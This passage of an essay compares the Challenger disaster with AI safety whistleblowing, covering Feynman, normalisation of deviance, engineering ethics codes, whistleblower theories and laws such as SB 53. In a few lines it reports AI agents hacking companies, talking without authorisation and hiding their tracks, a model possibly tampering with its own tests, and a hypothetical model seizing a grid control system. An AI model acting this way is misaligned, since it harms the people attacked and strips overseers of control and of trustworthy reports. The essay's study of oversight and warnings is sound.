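| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250.

The statisticians also estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure. They fitted a logistic curve, in which the probability of damage rises smoothly as the temperature falls, and combined it with estimates of how often damage would lead to failure. At 31°F, the forecast temperature for the launch, they put the risk at 13% or more. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to around 2%. The first figure is uncertain because there were no data for launches that cold, and the curve had to be extended 22 degrees below the coldest flight. That lack of data was also the engineers' reason for not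 wanting to launch.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

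Feynman also explained how damage could seem reassuring. On one flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that if a new bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack.

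### The evidence AI insiders have

Few AI warnings are as specific as Boisjoly's. He could name the part that might fail, explain why, and say when it would be dangerous to launch. To avoid the danger, NASA only had to wait for a warmer day. An acquaintance of Nielsen's at an AI startup put the chance of extinction at 50%, but there is no record like that of past shuttle flights to check this estimate against.

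Some AI insiders have had evidence much closer to Boisjoly's. In October 2026 twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face break-in. Citing *The New York Times*, they said that two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on the day of the letter that its new monitors, run on a replay of the incident, had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. If the lawmakers' account is right, this is the closest AI parallel to Boisjoly's memo, because the employees warned about a particular gap that the company could have fixed and executives put the schedule first.

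Even with all his evidence, Boisjoly could not prove that the seals would fail. AI staff who have to prove that a model is dangerous before anyone will delay it are likely to lose as he did, so they have reason to ask early whether they must prove danger or the company must prove safety. Companies do sometimes require a model to pass safety tests before release. OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 after it failed the company's own tests.

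### Silenced engineers or a shared mistake

In a 1996 study of the disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the trouble had started years before the launch. She described a "normalisation of deviance", in which a group gradually comes to accept warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. In her account, NASA and Thiokol had studied the damaged seals and kept flying, and each safe return made the next flight easier to approve. This differs from the popular version of the story, in which engineers knew the truth and managers silenced them.

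Boisjoly's testimony supports Vaughan's account. One of the charts he showed the night before the launch gave the reasons for continuing to fly with a joint that leaked, and he called the test results behind it his "comfort basis" for flying in normal conditions. He had already accepted a good deal of seal damage when he objected to launching in the cold. But Vaughan's account does not excuse the managers. They had grown used to damaged seals, but they still chose to overrule their engineers and failed to tell the launch officials about it.

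The two accounts imply different duties. If managers silenced people who knew better, an engineer's main duty is to hold firm at the decisive meeting and, if overruled, to take the objection higher. If the whole group had gradually come to accept the risk, the duty starts much earlier and falls on everyone who approved a flight, including the later dissenters. By the last night it may be too late to persuade anyone, and a person who has come to accept the risk along with the group may feel no alarm. There may also be no wrongdoing to report to a regulator. An AI tester can write down, before a test, which result would be bad enough to stop a release, and object when colleagues move the limit after seeing the result, which takes less courage than leaking but has to be done more often.

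### The lessons people draw for AI

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Vaughan's idea to Anthropic. When the company released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it disclosed that staff short of time had used the model to debug the software that tested it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could tamper with its own tests this way, and said it was monitoring the risk. The essay compares this to O-ring erosion, which was also documented, discussed and then accepted. It argues that each release without a catastrophe makes inadequate testing seem more normal. It recommends that no model help test itself without a documented reason and independent checks.

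The comparison fairly describes how standards slip, but it is weaker evidence of danger, because the O-rings had visibly burned and nobody has shown that Opus 4.6 corrupted its tests. Anthropic also disclosed the problem publicly, whereas NASA's senior launch officials were never told about the waivers on Challenger's boosters. Because outsiders know about Anthropic's practice, they can debate it, which takes some of the burden off employees.

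In 2025 the computer scientist Lee Pike wrote that it took a disaster to change NASA's attitude to risk, and that AI has not yet had one on that scale. He wants governments to enforce existing safety standards for AI in medicine, aviation and infrastructure before such a disaster happens. Pike concentrates on failures in products already in use and leaves aside the fear that AI will escape human control. Employees who know of such failures are in a position much like Boisjoly's, because they can document the defects and often have a regulator to report them to.

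In 2024 OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which had researched how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thought this was probably healthy and cited Challenger in support, though most people who worry about AI safety draw the opposite conclusion from it. He wrote that managers had ignored safety teams' concerns before both the Challenger and Columbia disasters, so a company should make safety part of every team's work. One reader replied that this showed the danger of ignoring a safety team, not that a company would be safer without one. Another objected that the superalignment team did research and was never an internal watchdog. Ball called that a fair point but stood by his analysis.

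Challenger is a difficult case for Ball, because the people who objected at Thiokol worked on the booster itself, which is roughly the arrangement he recommends, and their managers still overruled them. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, titled its chapter on NASA's safety staff "The Silent Safety Program" because they had played so little part. Ball also told a reader that a single example of a model behaving as people worried about extinction predict would be a start. There has been at least one since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked into companies, communicated with one another without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks.

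Two former OpenAI employees chose other comparisons. William Saunders, who left the superalignment team in 2024, said he used to ask himself whether the company was more like the Apollo programme or the *Titanic*. Apollo had enough backup to bring a crippled spacecraft home, while the *Titanic* sailed with too few lifeboats. He decided OpenAI was more like the *Titanic* and resigned. Robinson chose nuclear plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works as AI grows more capable. Constantin reports that OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

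Neither man needed a measurement like Boisjoly's or had to reveal a secret. An employee can judge from daily experience whether an organisation is careful, and can share that judgement publicly without leaking a test result. But outsiders will find it harder to check than a photograph of a burnt seal.

### The price of speaking up in 2026

Many people in the industry say they keep quiet, as Russell did. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers surveyed said they had stayed silent about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. The survey, run by Movchan Agency, asked about concerns over "safety, capability, or accuracy", so it counts someone who let an exaggerated sales claim pass the same as someone who kept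 quiet about a danger. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than the staff of frontier labs. The survey is decent evidence that people in the industry fear speaking up, but a poor guide to how many serious warnings go unheard.

OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang will not have calmed that fear. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that all three had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.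 CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company as saying they had broken "the trust essential to our work".

The House Democrats' letter adds that OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. A company with trade secrets to protect has some reason to object to disappearing messages, but their use does not show what the researchers told Greenblatt. Both sides could be partly right, since an employer can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

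McDonald's case shows how much the listener matters. He spoke to a presidential commission that Thiokol could not dismiss, whereas Korbak was dealing with investigators whom OpenAI had invited in and whose access it controlled. Members of Congress also defended McDonald and threatened the government contracts that Thiokol depended on. The twenty Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to answer eleven sets of questions by 13 November. They were in the minority party and made no threat to take away OpenAI's main customer.

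## Engineering codes: public safety before the employer

When Jerry Mason told Bob Lund to put on his management hat, he was asking Lund to set aside the paramountcy clause, the central rule of American engineering ethics. People who think AI insiders must speak up can cite the clause as a written rule, whereas the Manhattan Project and Challenger give them only examples.

Engineering codes have not always put public safety first. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers told members that their first professional obligation was to protect the client's or employer's interests. By 1947 a joint council of engineering societies was asking engineers to have "due regard" for public safety, and in 1974 it changed this to a duty to hold safety paramount. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) dates its present code to 1964 but has amended it many times since.

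### What the codes require

The current NSPE text, revised in 2019, requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules their judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, they must notify their employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". They do not first have to prove the danger or exhaust the company's internal channels. For Thiokol's engineers, whose client was NASA, following this rule would have meant telling NASA on the telephone that they still objected. But engineers have to work out for themselves which other authority is appropriate, and the term hardly covers a newspaper.

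Engineers must also keep an employer's information confidential unless the law or the code authorises or requires them to reveal it, so the duty to notify overrides confidentiality. A separate clause protecting employers' technical processes has no such exception. An engineer who gave a test report to a regulator could still be challenged over how much of it she needed to disclose.

The Association for Computing Machinery, an international computing society, uses softer language. ACM (2018) obliges computing professionals to report signs of risks that might cause harm. If their leaders do nothing, "it may be necessary" to blow the whistle, though careless reporting can also do harm. Professionals may disclose confidential material only to appropriate authorities, and only if it is evidence of a breach of the law, the organisation's rules or the code itself. The exception for breaches of the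 code is broad. Under the code, leaders should keep the public good central, so a memo showing that they had ignored a serious risk would arguably be evidence of a breach.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society for AI researchers, adapted ACM's code with few changes in January 2019. Under the AAAI code, a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict needs frequent reassessment, "or it should not be deployed". A lab that followed this rule could not require its staff to prove a model dangerous as a condition for delaying its release.

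The IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics* for software engineers, written with ACM and published in 1999, is firmer. It requires software engineers, "as appropriate", to tell suitable people or authorities about any actual or potential danger that they reasonably believe the software poses to users, the public or the environment. It also forbids managers from punishing anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project.

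| Code | Whom it binds | Telling outsiders | Confidentiality | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE | Engineers, and NSPE members in particular | Required if someone overrules the engineer and life or property is in danger | Gives way where the law or the code authorises or requires disclosure | The code names nobody; state boards apply their own rules to licence holders |
| IEEE Computer Society and ACM | Anyone who claims or aspires to be a software engineer | Required "as appropriate", to suitable people or authorities | Applies only where consistent with the law and the public interest | The code names nobody |
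| ACM | ACM members; a guide for all computing professionals | "May be necessary" if leaders fail to act | Exception for evidence of a breach, shown only to appropriate authorities | ACM, against members |
| AAAI | AAAI members; a guide for all AI professionals | Same as ACM | Same as ACM | AAAI, against members |

The computing codes agree partly because the same people wrote them. The computer scientist Don Gotterbarn chaired the task forces behind both the software engineering code and the ACM code, and AAAI borrowed its code from ACM. The three codes are therefore closer to one opinion about what technical staff owe than to three separate ones.

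### Whether the codes reach AI staff

In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), Gotterbarn said the ACM code's answer to whether to help with things that are bad for society is no, "a thousand times". ACM has little power to make anyone comply. Under its enforcement procedures, it hears complaints only about members, normally within 180 days, and can decline any of them. If a case goes to the full council, three-quarters of its members must agree to any sanction, the heaviest of which is expulsion.

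A researcher expelled from one of these societies would keep their job, whereas a civil engineer who loses a state licence can no longer sign off plans. Most AI researchers have no licence, and many have never joined any of the societies. The software engineering code applies to anyone who claims to be a software engineer, but many people at OpenAI and Anthropic have the title "member of technical staff" and could say they don't claim to be software engineers.

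Engineering societies can't do much to protect people who follow the codes, either. Salvador Castro, an engineer at the medical equipment company Air-Shields, found a dangerous flaw in one of its infant incubators that would have been cheap to fix. When he threatened to tell the Food and Drug Administration, the company fired him. The textbook *Engineering Ethics* recounts that an IEEE society investigated, gave him an award in 2001 and promised to file a brief supporting him in court, but the society had no power over Air-Shields.

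The philosopher Michael Davis, who worked on both the software engineering code and ACM's, thinks a code can bind people without an enforcer. His essay *Thinking Like an Engineer*, which the textbook chapter *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* reprints in part, starts from Lund's change of mind. Davis treats a code as a convention among professionals. If only one engineer refuses to approve something unsafe, the manager will probably find a more obliging colleague. If engineers all expect one another to refuse, the manager has nobody else to ask, and each engineer can resist pressure more easily. Every engineer benefits from this, so one who breaks the code while still claiming to be an engineer takes unfair advantage of the others. Cherri Pancake, then ACM's president, similarly called its code "a contract among ourselves as professionals".

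One reply is that AI research is not yet a profession, so it has no such convention to break. *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* lists three marks of a profession: advanced expertise, self-regulation and a commitment to some public good. AI researchers have the expertise, and many of them care about the public good, but no body of researchers controls who may enter the field or sets standards that researchers expect one another to keep. A researcher who refuses to approve a release has little reason to expect the next person to refuse too. The employee letters of 2026 may be the start of a convention, because people who sign a public letter learn how many colleagues agree with them. But the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked governments to act and made no commitments to one another.

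This reply defeats only the argument that the duty to warn comes from belonging to a profession. If the duty comes from what AI staff know, the codes are still evidence of what other technical people have thought reasonable to ask of themselves.

### A proposal to license AI engineers

In 2025 the law professor Chinmayi Sharma, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposed making AI engineering a profession by law. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. To get one, they would have to complete standard training and show competence, and they could lose it if their work fell below a minimum standard of care. The profession would write its own technical and ethical standards and police its own members. If an employer wanted to cut corners, an engineer could object that doing so would be malpractice.

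Sharma's leading example is the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds within months, and built, tested and deployed some in four weeks. Researchers who examined 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course found none fit for clinical use, but hospitals were already using such tools on patients.

Another legal scholar, Bryan Choi, doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because the field is new and has not agreed on standards. Sharma replies that these are reasons to professionalise, because it would force the field to mature. Her reply is more convincing for medical tools, which engineers know how to test, than for frontier models. There is no accepted test for whether a model will escape its developers' control, so a licensing body would have to learn its standards largely from the few labs whose staff it was supposed to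 discipline. A licence to build commercial products might also not cover models that a lab uses only internally, including the unreleased models that worried staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

Sharma also addresses protectionism, the risk that members of a licensed profession could use their control over entry to keep out competitors. Large labs could pay for training and compliance far more easily than a start-up or a volunteer project. Licensing would at least let AI staff refuse an order for a reason that a manager must take seriously, which they cannot do now.

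### When a warning becomes a duty

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed a much-cited test of when an employee may warn the public and when they must. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces it in De George's own words. An engineer may go public about a product's safety if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. the engineer has told their superiors about the concern;
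3. the superiors have not dealt with it, and the engineer has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

Going public becomes an obligation only if two further conditions hold:

4. the engineer has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong;
5. there is strong evidence that making the information public will in fact prevent the harm.

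Suppose an evaluator at a Californian frontier lab is testing a model due for release in ten days. In 9 of 20 trials, the model takes over a realistic copy of a power grid's control system without human help. She recommends a delay. Her manager answers that the released version will have safeguards against hacking, and keeps the release date.

An attack on a real grid could kill people, but only if someone gets past the safeguards or the model acts on its own. De George wrote of harm that a product "will" do, and the employee cannot show that the model will do harm. *The De George Criteria*, a summary for computing students, requires only a substantial threat, which she can show. She has told her manager but not the board, and ten days is not long to get its attention. If she reaches the directors and they support the manager, De George would probably permit her to go public.

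He probably wouldn't require it. Her logs show what the model can do without safeguards, but an impartial observer would also want to see trials with the safeguards on, so she should ask to run those next. She would have a harder time finding strong evidence that publicity would prevent an attack. The company might release the model anyway, and criminals could learn from a news story which model to try.

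On the same facts, the NSPE rule would require her to notify an appropriate authority as soon as the manager overruled her, if the release did endanger life or property. The ACM and AAAI codes would require her to report the risk, and she might then need to report it outside her organization. The disagreement is smaller if she goes to a regulator, because De George was writing about telling the public. A confidential report reveals less to criminals and competitors, so it is easier to justify on weaker evidence.

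Some textbook writers are stricter than De George. *Whistle-blowing and morality* quotes one engineering ethics text that obliges engineers to blow the whistle whenever they are permitted to. The essay calls this "a dreadful obligation" and cites the political scientist Fred Alford, who wrote that most whistleblowers who lose their jobs go on to lose their homes. That is a good reason for De George's extra conditions, since it is a lot to ask people to risk their homes for a warning that probably won't work.

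### Davis's alternative: complicity

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Davis argues that the standard theory, best known in De George's version, does not fit the facts about whistleblowers. In *On complicity theory* (2006), Kline calls Davis's three problems the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure. Whistleblowers usually suffer more than an ordinary duty to prevent harm would require. Sometimes there is no harm left to prevent, and when there is, they seldom prevent it. Davis's main example is Boisjoly, who testified after the seven astronauts had died. De George's conditions make it hard to explain why he had a duty to testify.

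Davis bases the duty to speak out on complicity instead. Employees must reveal what they know if they learned it through work they do voluntarily, the organisation is doing something seriously wrong, and their own work will contribute to that wrong unless they speak. They need good reasons for believing this, and they have to be right. They do not need to show that speaking will prevent any harm. On this view, Boisjoly had to testify because his silence would have helped Thiokol mislead the inquiry.

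Kline defends the standard theory and thinks Davis misread either the theory or the cases. He also argues that preventing harm easily explains why governments and the public protect whistleblowers whose disclosures may damage a company's reputation, lower its share value and lead to job losses, and that complicity cannot explain this. Boisjoly's case gives Kline some support, because future shuttle crews needed protection and NASA did change its launch procedures.

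How Davis's test applies to the evaluator depends a good deal on what the company publishes. If its safety report cites her tests but leaves out the nine takeovers, her work helps deceive the public. She then has a duty to correct the report, even if nobody can stop the release. If the report gives her result and explains why managers accepted the risk, it is harder to say that her work contributes to a wrong. However, Davis's view seems too lenient on the evaluator's colleagues. Someone in another department who learned of the omission would have no duty to reveal it because he had contributed nothing to it, even though he could warn people just as well as she could.

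### What the law protects

A statute can make it unlawful for a company to fire the evaluator, which no engineering code can do. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety, has been in force since 1 January 2026. As METR explains in a guide updated that July, California-based employees whose job includes assessing or managing risk are protected when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the death or injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, through listed routes such as autonomous cyberattacks or loss of control. Other employees in California are protected when they report a breach of the law.

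SB 53 would therefore protect the evaluator if she took her result to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a supervisor or colleague with power to act on it, but not if she took it to a newspaper.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to METR, it imposes the same obligations as SB 53, including whistleblower protections, but requires more detailed safety frameworks and faster incident reports. But METR cites no whistleblower clause from the act, so staff in New York would be safer relying on the state's general whistleblower law, which already covers dangers to public health and safety. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. It bans retaliation for disclosing a violation in good faith and does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so METR thinks it may protect someone who goes to the press.

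In the European Union, developers of the most capable models have had safety obligations since August 2025, and the European AI Office has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The office runs an online tool for whistleblowers. The EU Whistleblowing Directive protects employees who report breaches of the AI Act if their contracts come under EU law, so an engineer on a Californian contract cannot count on its protection. In limited cases, such as imminent danger to the public, the directive also protects people who disclose breaches publicly.

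*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) identifies several legal gaps that would affect the evaluator. Finding dangers is her job, and in some states an employer can argue that whistleblower law does not cover what employees say as part of their normal duties. If she worked for an outside testing firm, she might have no protection at all. If she were in the United States on a work visa, losing her job could force her to leave the country before a court heard her case. Equity makes up 44–57% of an Anthropic engineer's pay, by self-reported figures, and existing statutes do not explicitly protect it. Ganz and Koch nevertheless advise American legislators against protecting disclosure to the public, because it has no precedent in the country.

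The codes and the American statutes thus mostly direct an insider to officials rather than journalists, but they differ on whether she must report. NSPE's rule makes notification a duty, while SB 53 protects employees who report but does not require them to.

### What happened to people who spoke up

AIWI has collected cases that give some idea of what a warning achieves and what the whistleblower loses by giving it. It found more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies and had published 22 by March 2026. It chose those that concerned AI safety or the frontier AI companies. Six of the 22 name the whistleblower. AIWI worked from public information and asked the whistleblowers to review the drafts, but did not contact the companies.

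All six named cases affected the company in some way. AIWI links Lukasz Krupski's disclosures about Tesla's driver-assistance system to a recall of two million vehicles, and Jack Poulson's protest at Google to the end of a product he feared would aid authoritarian surveillance. But it also counts greater public or regulatory scrutiny as impact, which almost any well-publicised complaint brings. It credits only two people with significantly influencing new laws: Kokotajlo, for SB 53, and Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, for European and British rules on online platforms.

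The personal consequences varied. Shane Jones, who warned about violent images from Microsoft's image generator, still works at the company. Others have founded non-profits or kept working in the field. Krupski has won two legal cases but is still in a dispute that began in 2021.

A perfect record of impact means little in a collection like this, because whistleblowers whose warnings had an effect are more likely to become case studies than those whom everybody ignored. NASA and Thiokol made a similar selection error when they looked only at the flights with damaged seals. AIWI also campaigns for whistleblowers and encourages readers to share these stories with insiders. Alford's grim finding has the opposite bias, because it concerns only people who lost their jobs. The evaluator can't estimate her own chances from either source.

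The anonymous cases, from March 2025 to February 2026, are more informative about how companies respond to leaks. Six concern OpenAI and five xAI. AIWI reports that OpenAI built a tool that used internal Slack messages and email to identify which employees had access to leaked information. If the evaluator were the only person outside management with the results of those 20 trials, withholding her name from a journalist would do little to hide her identity.
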